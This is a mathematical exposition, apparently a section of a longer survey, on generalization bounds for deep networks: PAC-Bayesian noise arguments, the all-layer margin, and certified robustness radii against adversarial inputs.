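For 10,000 held-out inputs and $\delta=0.01$, the added term is about 0.016. If none of the 10,000 breaks a limit, we can get a tighter bound. If the true share of inputs that break a limit were above 0.046 per cent, the probability of seeing no violations in 10,000 inputs would be below 1 per cent. This method also works for the thresholds themselves, without doubling them, as long as we fix them before looking at the held-out inputs.

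To check whether the limits hold for a particular network, one can therefore count how often they fail on a held-out set. This gives the error rate directly but doesn't explain it. The theorems are meant to explain good performance on new data using only the training data and the weights.

### Carrying the conditions over one at a time

Nagarajan and Kolter reach a similar conclusion by a different method. Their starting point is a PAC-Bayesian bound. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the usual name for guarantees that hold with high probability up to a small error. "Bayesian" refers to a prior, a probability distribution over weights that we choose before seeing the data. Such a bound applies to a network with random weights, here the trained weights $W$ with independent bell-curve noise of standard deviation $s$ added to each one. If the prior is the same noise around the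 initial weights $Z$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the noisy network's average error on new data exceeds its average error on $n$ training examples by at most

$$2\sqrt{\frac{\|W-Z\|^2/s^2+\ln(2n/\delta)}{n-1}}.$$

More noise gives a smaller bound. If training moved the weights a distance of 10, with $n=50{,}000$ and $\delta=0.01$, the bound is about 0.90 for noise of 0.1 and about 0.45 for noise of 0.2. Intuitively, a network that still works after heavy noise doesn't need precise weights, so training can't have stored much about the particular sample in them.

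To draw conclusions about the network without noise, we need to know that the noise has little effect. If it changes an input's margin by less than $\gamma/2$, and the noisy margin is above $\gamma/2$, then the original margin is positive and the prediction is right. We can check this on the training data but not on new data, and if we assumed it for new data, we would be assuming much of what we need to prove.

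Earlier work avoided the problem by requiring a single draw of noise to be harmless at every possible input, which brings back the product of spectral norms. Nagarajan and Kolter instead fix an input first and require only that all but a small fraction of noise draws, at most $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ training examples, are harmless there. With 50,000 examples, that limit is about 0.45 per cent. Inputs that fail the requirement count as possible errors, so they have to prove that such inputs are rare.

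Whether an input passes depends on how the weights act on it. If we add noise to the weights of layer $i$, the input of a unit in a later layer $j$ shifts by a random amount with standard deviation

$$s\;\times\;\|\text{the unit's row of the Jacobian from layer } i \text{ to layer } j\|\;\times\;\|\text{the values entering layer } i\|.$$

With noise of 0.01, a row of length 3 and incoming values of length 10, the typical shift is 0.01 × 3 × 10 = 0.3. For a given noise level, the shift depends only on quantities measured at that input, so it stays moderate if they do. This leads to conditions much like Wei and Ma's limits, which must hold on every training example. The proof then extends them to new inputs in a relaxed form.

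| Quantity | On the training data | On most new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-layer norm | At most $a$ | At most $2a$ |
| Length of each row of an interlayer Jacobian | At most $b$ | At most $2b$ |
| Interlayer Jacobian norm | At most $c$ | At most $2c$ |
| Absolute value of each ReLU's input | At least $p$ | At least $p/2$ |
| Margin | At least $\gamma$ | Above 0 |

The gap between the two columns is a margin for noise. If noise changes a quantity by less than half the gap, and the noisy network is inside the relaxed limit by at least half the gap, then the original network is inside that limit too.

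The argument could be circular, because the formula for the shift assumes that the earlier layers behave well at the input in question, and we don't yet know this for a new input. Nagarajan and Kolter therefore order the conditions from the first layer to the last. Within a layer, the Jacobian norms come first, followed by their rows, the hidden-layer norm and the ReLU inputs. Each group of conditions has to be stable under noise only at inputs where all the earlier groups hold in relaxed form.

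Let $q_r$ be the share of new inputs that break any of the first $r$ groups of relaxed conditions, and let $\varepsilon$ stand for the PAC-Bayesian term. The proof shows that

$$q_r\;\le\;q_{r-1}+\varepsilon.$$

To get from $r-1$ to $r$, we count the inputs that have already broken a condition as failures. They make up at most a share $q_{r-1}$ of all inputs. On the rest, the $r$-th group is stable under noise, so the PAC-Bayesian bound for the noisy network also applies to the original. The training data satisfy every condition, so the step adds only $\varepsilon$. The first group needs no earlier conditions, and repeating the step $R$ times gives $q_R\le R\varepsilon$.

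The margin comes last, and the error rate on new data is then at most the share of training examples with margin below $\gamma$, plus $(R+1)\varepsilon$. There are at most four groups per layer, so with ten layers and $\varepsilon=0.01$ the added term can reach 0.41. Wei and Ma use indicators to put all their limits into one loss, so they incur the statistical error only once, but each limit makes that loss steeper. Nagarajan and Kolter's noise doesn't pass through such indicators, but they incur the statistical error again for every group.

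Nagarajan and Kolter's final bound applies to the trained network with its weights unchanged. Noise appears only in the proof. Earlier bounds that used a network's tolerance to noise on the training data applied either to the noisy network or to a compressed version with altered weights, because there was no known way to show that the tolerance extends to new inputs. The paper's main contribution is a way to show this.

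### The trouble with ReLU inputs near zero

Trained networks tend to satisfy the other conditions with moderate values. The condition on ReLU inputs is the main problem, because the bound grows in proportion to $1/p$.

The condition is needed because the ReLU has a kink at zero. If a unit's input is 0.001, a shift of −0.002 changes the unit's slope from 1 to 0 and removes it from every Jacobian that passes through it. As long as no unit switches on or off, noise passes through the network as it would through a chain of fixed matrices, and the formula for the shift is valid. Nagarajan and Kolter guarantee this by making the noise too small to switch any unit, so the unit whose input is closest to zero determines how much noise the whole network may have.

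The same jump makes the rate $\beta_m$ in Wei and Ma's theorem infinite, so their Appendix F adds another indicator for each layer. Let $u$ be the smallest absolute value of any ReLU input in the layer at $x$, and $p$ the smallest such value on the training data. The indicator is

$$\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } u\le p/2,\\ 2u/p-1 & \text{if } p/2\le u\le p,\\ 1 & \text{if } u\ge p.\end{cases}$$

A unit can switch only at an input where $u=0$. Around any such input, the indicator is 0 and the augmented loss is constant at 1, so the jump in the Jacobian doesn't affect the loss. Everywhere else, small changes to the input don't change the Jacobians, and all the terms with $\beta_m$ disappear. But the new indicator has a slope of $2/p$, so the rate that was infinite is now finite but very large.

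Nagarajan and Kolter measured the size of the resulting term in networks with 40 units per layer, trained on 4,096 MNIST images. The terms from the other conditions were mostly between 1 and 100. The term from this condition was around 10,000 when they left out the 5 per cent of training examples with the smallest ReLU inputs, and orders of magnitude larger when they included every example. Leaving out the half of the units with inputs closest to zero for each image reduced it to around 100. Neither reduced version gives a valid bound, but they show that a small minority of units and examples account for most of the term's size. In networks with 1,280 units per layer, the smallest input was so close to zero that the computer rounded it to zero, which left the term undefined.

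The limit probably holds for new inputs. If ReLU inputs are spread evenly around zero, and we ignore the effect of training, a new example has only about a $1/(2n)$ chance of coming closer to zero than half the smallest training value. New inputs easily satisfy such a small limit, but dividing by it makes the bound too large to be useful.

Nagarajan and Kolter suggest allowing a small share of the units to switch, as some earlier work on noisy and compressed networks did, but they leave this to future research. Smooth activations remove the condition but add the curvature terms and an extra factor of a Jacobian norm. Wei and Ma can handle smooth activations because their limits also control how Jacobians change. They note that it isn't obvious how to extend the PAC-Bayesian argument in the same way, since it relies on slopes staying constant under small changes.

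### Shifted and deliberately chosen inputs

All these results concern how often a limit fails on inputs from the training distribution. If the distribution shifts, a weaker guarantee still holds as long as no set of inputs becomes too much more common. For example, if at most 0.046 per cent of inputs break a limit, as in the held-out example, and the shift makes no set of inputs more than 50 times as frequent, then at most 2.3 per cent break it after the shift. An entirely new kind of input, such as images from a different camera, may have had a frequency of zero before the shift, and then no such multiple exists.

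Someone who can choose the inputs can pick the ones where the limit fails. For the earlier function with the hidden slope of 1001, any input above 10 will do. Adversarial images pose the same problem less obviously. The precise changes an attacker makes may almost never occur in nature, so even taken together they can have a frequency close to zero.

We can still use the limits to check individual inputs. We compute a new input's norms and flag the input if any norm exceeds its limit. This requires no label, and we can estimate how often the check will flag ordinary inputs by counting how many it flags in held-out data. Hidden-layer norms take almost no extra computation, since the network computes the hidden-layer values anyway. Jacobian norms take more, so a practical check would use only a few of the hundreds that Wei and Ma limit.

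Such a check would catch an error only if the network is unusually steep at that input. In the small network $2\tanh(2x)$, the slope is more than twice its value at the training points everywhere between about −0.82 and 0.82. If an attacker moves the positive example from 1 to −0.1, the prediction changes, but the check flags the input because the slope there is 3.84. The check also flags 0.5, which the network classifies correctly.

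A linear classifier has the same Jacobian at every input, so a limit that holds on the training data also holds for new inputs. Small moves can still change its predictions. If the margin falls at a rate of 2 in the steepest direction, an example with a margin of 0.8 reaches the decision boundary after a move of 0.4, and measuring the Jacobian along the way would not reveal the move because it stays the same. Deep ReLU networks can behave in the same way over short distances, because they are linear wherever no unit switches on or off.

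A network is not necessarily steep at unusual inputs. Khromov and Singh searched a million blended images for points steeper than those in the training data. A check that rejected any input with a Jacobian norm above twice the training maximum would have accepted all of these images.

An attacker who knows the limits can also search only among inputs that satisfy them. The augmented loss does not prevent this, because within the limits it equals the original loss, which can be 1 because the network is wrong. The norms at one input also give no information about the points around it, so passing the check does not give a certified radius, which requires a proof covering every input within that radius.

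## Can one margin replace the many limits?

Lipschitz augmentation needs hundreds of separate thresholds for hidden-layer and Jacobian norms. *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification* (Wei and Ma, 2021) replaces them with one number per example, the all-layer margin. This margin is the size of the smallest combined perturbation to all layers that makes the network misclassify the example. Like the augmented loss, it is used in the proof and does not change the trained network.

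They wanted a bound for deep networks as simple as the one for linear classifiers. If a linear classifier with weight vector $w$ fits $n$ training inputs of length 1 with margins $\gamma_1,\dots,\gamma_n$, its error rate on new data is at most about

$$\frac{\|w\|}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\text{average of }1/\gamma_i^2}.$$

The earlier bounds for deep networks have no such simple form.

### Perturbing every layer at once

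Write the network as a chain of layers $f_1,\dots,f_k$. The perturbed network adds a vector to the output of each layer. Starting from $h_0=x$, it computes

$$h_i=f_i(h_{i-1})+\delta_i\,\|h_{i-1}\|,\qquad i=1,\dots,k.$$

An early perturbation passes through all the later layers, which also receive perturbations of their own. The all-layer margin is

$$m_F(x,y)=\min_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_k}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^k\|\delta_i\|^2}\quad\text{such that the perturbed network misclassifies }x.$$

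If the network is already wrong, no perturbation is necessary and the margin is 0. Otherwise it is positive.

The factor $\|h_{i-1}\|$ makes perturbations comparable across layers by scaling them to the size of each layer's input. Adding a vector of length 1 makes little difference to a layer whose inputs have length 100, but it could swamp one whose inputs have length 0.01. The factor also lets us interpret $\delta_i$ as a change in the weights. If a layer multiplies $h$ by $W$, then adding $\delta\|h\|$ to its output has the same effect on this input as replacing $W$ with $W+\delta h^\top/\|h\|$. That change has spectral norm $\|\delta\|$, the smallest of any weight change with this effect. So if we perturb only the layers that multiply by a matrix, the all-layer margin measures how far their weights must move in total before the network gets this example wrong.

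A linear classifier has only one layer. Suppose it predicts the sign of $w^\top x$, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and $\|x\|=1$. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the score to $w^\top x+\delta$. If $y\,w^\top x=0.8$, the smallest perturbation that brings the score to zero has size 0.8, so the all-layer margin equals the ordinary margin.

In a deep network, small perturbations at many layers can together change a prediction that none of them could change alone. Wei, Chen and Ma (2021), in *Statistically Meaningful Approximation*, illustrate this with a network that multiplies a number by $d$ weights, all equal to 1, and subtracts 0.5. At $x=1$ the score is 0.5 at any depth. To bring it to zero by changing one weight, we must reduce that weight by 0.5. With a hundred layers, we can instead reduce every weight by 0.0069, a perturbation with a combined size of only $\sqrt{100}\times0.0069=0.069$.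 The all-layer margin therefore shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$ while the ordinary margin stays the same.

They then insert a rounding step after every multiplication. It maps values of 2/3 or more to 1 and values below 1/3 to 0, and is linear in between. The score at $x=1$ is still 0.5, but rounding now erases small errors before they can accumulate, so the all-layer margin is at least 1/3 at any depth. The linear piece has slope 3 and maps 1/2 to itself, so the network's slope at the input 1/2 is $3^d$. Its worst-case Lipschitz constant is therefore exponential in depth despite the large all-layer margin at $x=1$.

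### Exchanging one network's layers for another's

The theory rests on Wei and Ma's Claim 2.5, which compares two chains $F$ and $\hat F$ with the same number of layers. For every example,

$$|m_F(x,y)-m_{\hat F}(x,y)|\;\le\;\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^k\|f_i-\hat f_i\|_{\text{op}}^2}.$$

Here $\|g\|_{\text{op}}$ is the largest value of $\|g(h)\|/\|h\|$ over all $h$. For two weight matrices, $\|f_i-\hat f_i\|_{\text{op}}$ is the spectral norm of their difference.

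To prove the claim, let $\delta^*$ be the smallest perturbation that makes $F$ misclassify $x$, and let $h_i^*$ be the values it produces, with $h_0^*=x$. We build a perturbation for $\hat F$ that makes up the difference between the two networks at each layer:

$$\hat\delta_i=\delta_i^*+\frac{f_i(h_{i-1}^*)-\hat f_i(h_{i-1}^*)}{\|h_{i-1}^*\|}.$$

Both networks start from $x$. Suppose the perturbed $\hat F$ has reached $h_{i-1}^*$. Its next layer then gives

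$$\hat f_i(h_{i-1}^*)+\hat\delta_i\|h_{i-1}^*\|=f_i(h_{i-1}^*)+\delta_i^*\|h_{i-1}^*\|=h_i^*,$$

because the two copies of $\hat f_i(h_{i-1}^*)$ cancel. By induction, $\hat F$ produces the same values as $F$ in every layer and ends with the same wrong prediction. (If some $h_{i-1}^*$ is zero, the two layers agree there as long as $\|f_i-\hat f_i\|_{\text{op}}$ is finite, and no correction is necessary.)

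The correction in layer $i$ has length at most $\|f_i-\hat f_i\|_{\text{op}}$, by the definition of that norm. By the triangle inequality, the combined size of $\hat\delta$ is then at most $m_F(x,y)$ plus the right-hand side of the claim. Since $m_{\hat F}(x,y)$ is the size of the smallest perturbation that works for $\hat F$, it is also at most this bound. Exchanging $F$ and $\hat F$ proves the inequality in the other direction.

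This argument does not use Lipschitz constants. The perturbation cancels the difference in the layer where it arises, so the later layers receive the same values they would have received otherwise and have no difference to magnify. This requires perturbing every layer we replace. Margins that perturb only the input or a single hidden layer, which several earlier papers studied, do not have this property. If we replace each of twenty layers with one that differs by 0.01, the all-layer margin changes by at most $0.01\times\sqrt{20}\approx0.045$, whether the layers' spectral norms are 2 or 200.

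### Complexities that add

The claim shortens the covering argument. For each layer, we make a finite list that contains a candidate within $\varepsilon_i$ of every permitted layer. Combinations of these candidates approximate the all-layer margin of every permitted network to within $\sqrt{\sum_i\varepsilon_i^2}$. This bound doesn't include the factor from the corresponding lemma for ordinary losses, which multiplied each $\varepsilon_i$ by the Lipschitz constant of everything after layer $i$.

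Suppose that the list for layer $i$ has a log-length of $C_i^2/\varepsilon_i^2$, where $C_i$ measures the complexity of the layer. The best division of a total error $\varepsilon$ then gives

$$\log\mathcal N(\varepsilon)\le\frac{(C_1+\cdots+C_k)^2}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

If each of twenty layers has complexity 10, the total complexity is 200. For the ordinary margin, if we know only that every layer's spectral norm is 2, the other nineteen layers multiply each layer's complexity by $2^{19}$, about 520,000.

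Theorem 2.3 turns this into a bound on error. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every network in the class that classifies all the training examples correctly has an error rate on new data of at most, leaving out constants,

$$\frac{\sum_iC_i}{\sqrt n}\,\sqrt{\text{average}_{\text{train}}\Big[\frac{1}{m_F(x,y)^2}\Big]}\;\log^2n\;+\;\frac{\log(1/\delta)+\log n}{n}.$$

This has the same form as the bound for linear classifiers, but the logarithm is not negligible, since $\log^2 n$ is about 117 for 50,000 examples.

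The bound averages over the examples because its proof uses the average of a smooth loss. Wei and Ma choose a loss that is 1 at margin 0 and falls towards 0 as the all-layer margin grows, at a rate set by a parameter $\beta$. A theorem for smooth losses, proved by Srebro and colleagues in 2010, bounds the expected loss by 1.5 times the average training loss plus a term proportional to $\beta C^2/n$, where $C=\sum_iC_i$. An example with all-layer margin $m$ has a loss of at most about $1/(\beta m^2)$, so a larger $\beta$ reduces the training loss but increases the second term. When $\beta$ is chosen to make the two equal, each is $C/\sqrt n$ times the square root of the average of $1/m^2$.

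Averaging makes the bound less sensitive to a few difficult examples. If 50,000 examples all have an all-layer margin of 1 and one margin then falls to 0.01, a bound based on the smallest margin becomes 100 times as large, while the bound in Theorem 2.3 grows by less than 10 per cent. A more general version of the theorem allows training errors and adds 1.5 times the training error rate to the bound.

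### How hidden-layer and Jacobian norms return

Computing the smallest perturbation of a deep network exactly is usually too hard. For smooth activations, Wei and Ma's Lemma 3.2 gives a lower bound on the all-layer margin from measurable quantities. The perturbations apply only to the outputs of the weight matrices, since the activations are fixed and need no lists.

At an example $(x,y)$, let $s_{i-1}(x)$ be the length of the vector that enters $W_i$, let $\sigma_{\text{out}\leftarrow i}(x)$ be the norm of the Jacobian from the output of $W_i$ to the output of the network, and let $\gamma(x,y)$ be the ordinary margin. A small perturbation $\delta_i$ moves the output of $W_i$ by $s_{i-1}(x)\|\delta_i\|$. The later layers magnify this by at most about $\sigma_{\text{out}\leftarrow i}(x)$. To first order, the margin of the perturbed network is therefore at least

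$$\gamma(x,y)-\sum_i s_{i-1}(x)\,\sigma_{\text{out}\leftarrow i}(x)\,\|\delta_i\|.$$

(A difference of two scores can change $\sqrt2$ times as fast as the vector of scores, but the final theorem omits constants of this size.) By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum is at most the combined size of the perturbation times the root of the sum of the squared coefficients. So the prediction stays correct until the combined size reaches about

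$$\frac{\gamma(x,y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i\big(s_{i-1}(x)\,\sigma_{\text{out}\leftarrow i}(x)\big)^2}}.$$

For the network with a hundred weights of 1, this gives $0.5/\sqrt{100}=0.05$, close to the true 0.069. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) uses a similar first-order expansion in each layer's weights to approximate how random noise in those weights changes a network's output.

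The approximation fails where the slopes change quickly. In the rounding network every slope is zero at $x=1$, so the formula gives an infinite margin. The true value is at most 0.5, since halving the first weight is enough to bring the score to zero. Lemma 3.2 corrects for this with a secondary term $\psi_i$, which accounts for how quickly the norms can change around the example. Leaving out constants, it states that

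$$m_F(x,y)\ge\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i\kappa_i(x,y)^2}},\qquad \kappa_i(x,y)=\frac{s_{i-1}(x)\,\sigma_{\text{out}\leftarrow i}(x)}{\gamma(x,y)}+\psi_i(x,y).$$

The term $\psi_i$ contains the same kinds of sums as the constants in Lipschitz augmentation.

These sums reappear because the full proof uses soft indicators again. It fixes one example, sets the thresholds at that example's own norms, and multiplies all the indicators by a factor that falls from 1 to 0 as the margin falls from its original value to zero. The product is 1 without a perturbation and 0 once the prediction is wrong. Since it falls at a rate of at most $\kappa_i$ as $\delta_i$ grows, it can't reach 0 until $\sum_i\kappa_i\|\delta_i\|$ is at least 1. The proof therefore still uses the many limits, but only in a calculation about one example at a time. The covering argument no longer involves them, so every example can have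 its own thresholds.

The secondary term can make the margin estimate far too small. For the tanh network $2\tanh(2x)$ at $x=1$, the perturbed output is $(2+\delta_2)\tanh(2+\delta_1)$. It reaches zero only if $\delta_1$ or $\delta_2$ falls to $-2$, so the all-layer margin is exactly 2. The first-order formula gives 1.98, but Lemma 3.2 gives 0.022, and nearly all of that reduction comes from the activation's curvature. The constants in the full proof lower the estimate further, to about 0.0014.

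Substituting the lower bound into the theory, and choosing the best relative weight for each layer's perturbation, gives Theorem 3.1. In its basic form, it bounds the error rate of a network with no training errors by

$$\frac{\log^2n}{\sqrt n}\Big(\sum_i\big(\text{average}_{\text{train}}[\kappa_i^2]\big)^{1/3}a_i^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}$$

plus a smaller term, again without constants. Here $a_i$ measures how far $W_i$ lies from a reference matrix.

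### What improves and what gets worse

The new bound calculates $\kappa_i$ for each example and then averages. Theorem 7.1, the bound from Lipschitz augmentation, takes the largest hidden-layer norm, the largest Jacobian norm and the smallest margin over the whole training set, even if they come from three different examples. The difference can be large:

| Training example | Hidden-layer norm | Jacobian norm | Margin | Norms multiplied, divided by margin |
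|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Worst value in each column | 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 1,000 |

There is little to gain if all the examples have similar norms. Every example had the same norms in the favourable twenty-layer network discussed earlier, and Theorem 3.1 still requires about $10^{11}$ training examples for that network, because $\psi_i$ grows with the cube of the depth, as the indicator terms did.

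Theorem 3.1 almost removes the penalty for choosing thresholds after seeing the data. With twenty weight matrices and 50,000 examples, the hundreds of threshold grids in Lipschitz augmentation could add about 0.21 to the bound. The corresponding term in Theorem 3.1 shrinks like $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$, and is below 0.01 for typical weight norms if we ignore its constant.

The main term can also shrink faster than $1/\sqrt n$. For any whole number $q$, we can average $1/m^q$ instead of $1/m^2$, and the bound then falls like $n^{-q/(q+2)}$, which is $n^{-3/4}$ for $q=6$. Suppose every example has the same all-layer margin $m$, and $C/(m\sqrt n)$ is 0.01. The bound is then proportional to 0.02 for $q=2$ and 0.006 for $q=6$. Multiplying by the factor of 117 gives 2.3 and 0.7, so, constants aside, only $q=6$ gives an informative bound. However, a larger $q$ gives more weight to the examples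 with the smallest margins, and no $q$ helps if $C/(m\sqrt n)$ is 1 or more. Wei and Ma doubt that earlier methods could reach such rates, because their proofs need many measured quantities to carry over to new data at once.

For ReLU networks, the bound no longer contains the inverse of the smallest ReLU input, only the all-layer margins and the weight norms. A unit's slope jumps when it switches, but if its input is 0.00000005, its output changes by only that much. The proof of Claim 2.5 uses the layers' values, not their slopes, so it holds for any activation.

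But nobody knows how to calculate that bound for a large ReLU network. Lemma 3.2 requires smooth activations, and the obvious substitute for ReLUs brings back the inverse inputs. A computer search can find perturbations that cause a misclassification, but the size of each one is only an upper bound on the all-layer margin, and an upper bound on the error requires a lower bound on the margin. Wei and colleagues describe optimising a loss built from the all-layer margin as computationally intractable, and Wei and Ma's training algorithm, AMO, uses an approximate search instead.

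The dependence on the weights is worse than before, because Claim 2.5 requires candidates close to each layer at every possible input, whereas the older lists had to be accurate only on the training data. Apart from a logarithmic factor, $a_i$ is the smaller of $\sqrt d\,\|W_i-A_i\|_F$ and $\|W_i-B_i\|_{1,1}$, where $d$ is the largest layer width, $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm, and $A_i$ and $B_i$ are reference matrices. The leading part of Theorem 7.1 uses the sum of the row lengths, which is never larger. The two match if $W_i-A_i$ has 512 rows of equal length. If all its entries are in one row of length 10, with values that follow a bell curve, the sum of the row lengths is 10 but $a_i$ is about 180.

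In a recurrent network, the original definition perturbs each use of the shared matrix separately. Wei, Chen and Ma instead perturb the parameters themselves, so one change applies at every step. If the hundred weights in the earlier example are a single shared weight, reducing it by 0.0069 is enough, so the margin is a tenth of the earlier 0.069. But the weight's complexity now counts once instead of a hundred times, so the ratio in the bound still falls tenfold.

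Wei and colleagues used this version to prove that transformers, the architecture behind most language models, can learn to imitate any Turing machine (a standard abstract model of a computer). In their result, the number of examples required grows only polynomially in the logarithm of the machine's running time. Their proof relies on rounding steps like those in the toy network and assumes that training finds the minimum of the intractable loss.

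## What does this guarantee against adversarial inputs?

The bounds so far limit the error rate on inputs drawn at random, but an attacker changes inputs deliberately to cause mistakes. For a single input, the guarantee against such changes is a certified radius, a distance within which we can prove that the prediction does not change. Lipschitz augmentation gives a valid but very small certified radius. The all-layer margin gives a guarantee for the whole population of inputs by bounding the share of new inputs on which an attack of a given size can succeed.

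### A radius from the worst-case Lipschitz constant

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved the standard certificate. If the network's vector of scores has worst-case Lipschitz constant $K$, no change to the input shorter than

$$\frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt2\,K}$$

can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. A change of length $r$ moves the vector of scores by at most $Kr$. The margin is a difference between two scores, and it shrinks fastest when one falls and the other rises by the same amount, which reduces it by $\sqrt2$ times the distance the vector moves. With a margin of 0.8 and $K=2$, the radius is 0.28. The cruder argument used earlier, which let both scores move by the full $Kr$, gave 0.2.

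Tsuzuku and colleagues also give a version of the guarantee for networks that end in a weight matrix. It replaces $\sqrt2K$ with the Lipschitz constant of the earlier layers times the length of the difference between the two classes' rows in the last matrix. If those rows are $(10,1)$ and $(10,0)$, the two scores can change a lot, but they mostly change together. The difference between the rows has length 1, so the radius is about 20 times larger than the standard formula gives.

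Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that once $K$ is known, computing the certificate takes a single run of the network. They also warn that the certificate shows a prediction to be stable, not correct, because a confidently wrong prediction gets a radius too. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least some chosen distance.

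A large margin alone does not protect a classifier. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary 56-layer classifier had a margin of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 image, but moving the image a distance of about 0.07 reduced the margin to zero. The classifier's true Lipschitz constant must therefore be at least 103, and no valid certified radius for that image can exceed 0.07, however precisely we calculate the constant.

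### A radius from the augmented loss

The augmented loss $\tilde\ell$ gives a different certificate. Let $\tilde K$ be its Lipschitz constant with respect to the input, and suppose that $\tilde\ell(x)=0$, as it is for every training example with a margin of at least $\gamma$. The augmented loss is then below 1 at any point $x'$ closer to $x$ than $1/\tilde K$. The original ramp loss is never larger than the augmented loss, so it is also below 1, and the margin at $x'$ is positive. The original network therefore classifies every input within $1/\tilde K$ of $x$ correctly. If $0<\tilde\ell(x)<1$, the same argument gives a radius of $(1-\tilde\ell(x))/\tilde K$.

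We can get $\tilde K$ from the release-Lipschitz constant of the first layer. The input affects the loss only through $V_1=W_1x$, since the first layer's Jacobian is always $W_1$. Moving the input by $r$ moves $V_1$ by at most $\|W_1\|r$, so

$$\tilde K\le\|W_1\|\,\tilde\kappa_{V_1}.$$

For the network with ten weight matrices and every threshold equal to 1, the indicators contributed 11,880 to $\tilde\kappa_{V_1}$ and the loss contributed 30. With $\|W_1\|=1$, the radius is $1/11{,}910$, or about 0.000084. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, changing one value by one step moves the image by 0.0039, about 47 times the radius. The certificate is valid, but it covers no other image that can be stored with these pixel values.

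The standard certificate gives a much larger radius on this network. Each weight matrix has a threshold of 1, so its spectral norm is at most 1, and the standard radius at a margin of 1 is 0.71. Augmentation can help only where the product of the norms is large. The table gives both radii when every weight matrix has norm 2 and all the longer stretches still have thresholds of 1.

| Weight matrices | Radius from the product of norms | Radius from the augmented loss |
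|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00069 | 0.000033 |
| 20 | 0.00000067 | 0.0000046 |

With twenty matrices the augmented loss gives the larger radius, by a factor of about seven, but neither radius is of any practical use.

Part of the problem is that the theorem's bound is loose. For the tanh network $2\tanh(2x)$, the decision boundary is at zero, a distance of 1 from the training point $x=1$. The theorem's constant gives a radius of about 0.0006, while the augmented loss's actual steepest slope, 15.6, gives 0.064. The network's true Lipschitz constant gives a larger radius, 0.48. With ten copies of the network in a row, the augmented loss's steepest slope gives the larger radius, 0.0042, compared with 0.0000019 from the true Lipschitz constant. The boundary is still at a distance of 1.

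Wherever any norm reaches twice its threshold, the augmented loss is 1 and this certificate's radius is 0, even if the network classifies all nearby inputs correctly. For example, the tanh network correctly classifies 0.5 and every input less than 0.5 away from it, but the augmented loss at 0.5 is 1. A new input also has no label. We can use the predicted class instead, but the certificate then shows only that the prediction is stable.

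The all-layer margin gives a radius without any thresholds. If adding $\delta$ to the input causes a misclassification, then so does leaving the input alone and adding $W_1\delta$ to the first layer's output. In the definition of the all-layer margin, that is a perturbation of size $\|W_1\delta\|/\|x\|$. So the prediction cannot change within a distance of

$$\frac{m_F(x,y)\,\|x\|}{\|W_1\|}.$$

For the tanh network at $x=1$, this radius is $2\times1/2=1$, exactly the distance to the boundary. But we can rarely calculate the all-layer margin exactly. Using Wei and Ma's lower bound instead, about 0.0014 here, reduces the radius to 0.0007.

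### How often can an attack succeed on new inputs?

Let $B(x)$ be the attack region, the set of inputs that an attacker may substitute for $x$, such as all inputs within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$. The robust error rate is the share of inputs $x$ for which the network misclassifies at least one point of $B(x)$. It is never lower than the ordinary error rate and can be much higher.

For very small attacks, the augmented loss already gives a bound. An attack of length $\varepsilon$ can succeed only where $\tilde\ell(x)\ge1-\tilde K\varepsilon$, so the share of such inputs is at most

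$$\frac{\mathbb E_{\text{new}}[\tilde\ell]}{1-\tilde K\varepsilon}.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is half of $1/\tilde K$, the robust error rate is at most twice the bound on the ordinary error rate. But for the network with ten matrices and thresholds of 1, this guarantee covers only perturbations of length at most 0.00004.

Wei and Ma handle larger regions with the adversarial all-layer margin, the smallest all-layer margin of any point in the attack region:

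$$m_F^{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\min_{x'\in B(x)}m_F(x',y).$$

The smallest all-layer margin over the region is positive only if the network classifies the whole region correctly. Claim 2.5, the key inequality for the all-layer margin, extends to this minimum almost immediately. Suppose that replacing the layers of $F$ with those of $\hat F$ changes the all-layer margin by at most $D$ at every input. At the point of the region where $F$ has its smallest margin, the margin of $\hat F$ is larger by at most $D$. The smallest margin of $\hat F$ over the region therefore exceeds that of $F$ by at most $D$. The same argument with the networks swapped shows that the two minima differ by at most $D$.

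The covering argument then still applies without changes, and the attack does not increase the measured size of the class. The lists of candidate layers are already accurate at every possible input, including any an attacker might choose.

The result is Theorem 4.1. For a network with smooth activations and no robust errors on the training data, it bounds the robust error rate on new data, with high probability and leaving out constants, by

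$$\frac{\log^2n}{\sqrt n}\Big(\sum_i\big(\text{average}_{\text{train}}[(\kappa_i^{\text{adv}})^2]\big)^{1/3}a_i^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}$$

plus a smaller term. Here $a_i$ is the same measure of the weights as in Theorem 3.1, and

$$\kappa_i^{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\max_{x'\in B(x)}\kappa_i(x',y).$$

$\kappa_i$ is therefore made up of the hidden-layer norms, Jacobian norms and margin at the worst point of each training example's attack region. As in the ordinary theorem, averaging a power higher than the square makes the bound shrink faster with $n$.

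The worst point matters most when it is close to the decision boundary, because $\kappa_i$ contains the inverse of the margin. Suppose an example has a margin of 0.8, and the margin falls at a rate of 2 in the steepest direction. An attack of length 0.3 reduces the margin to 0.2. If every example is like this and the other quantities stay the same, the leading part of the bound quadruples, so we need about 16 times as many examples to offset it. At a length of 0.4, the margin reaches zero and the theorem no longer applies.

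According to Wei and Ma, this was the first direct bound on the robust error of deep networks. Earlier work had bounded a relaxed version of the robust loss, and for deep networks those bounds contained the product of the weight norms. One earlier paper proved that this product is unavoidable for methods that combine Rademacher complexity with the ordinary margin. That result does not apply to the adversarial all-layer margin, because its definition involves perturbing every layer.

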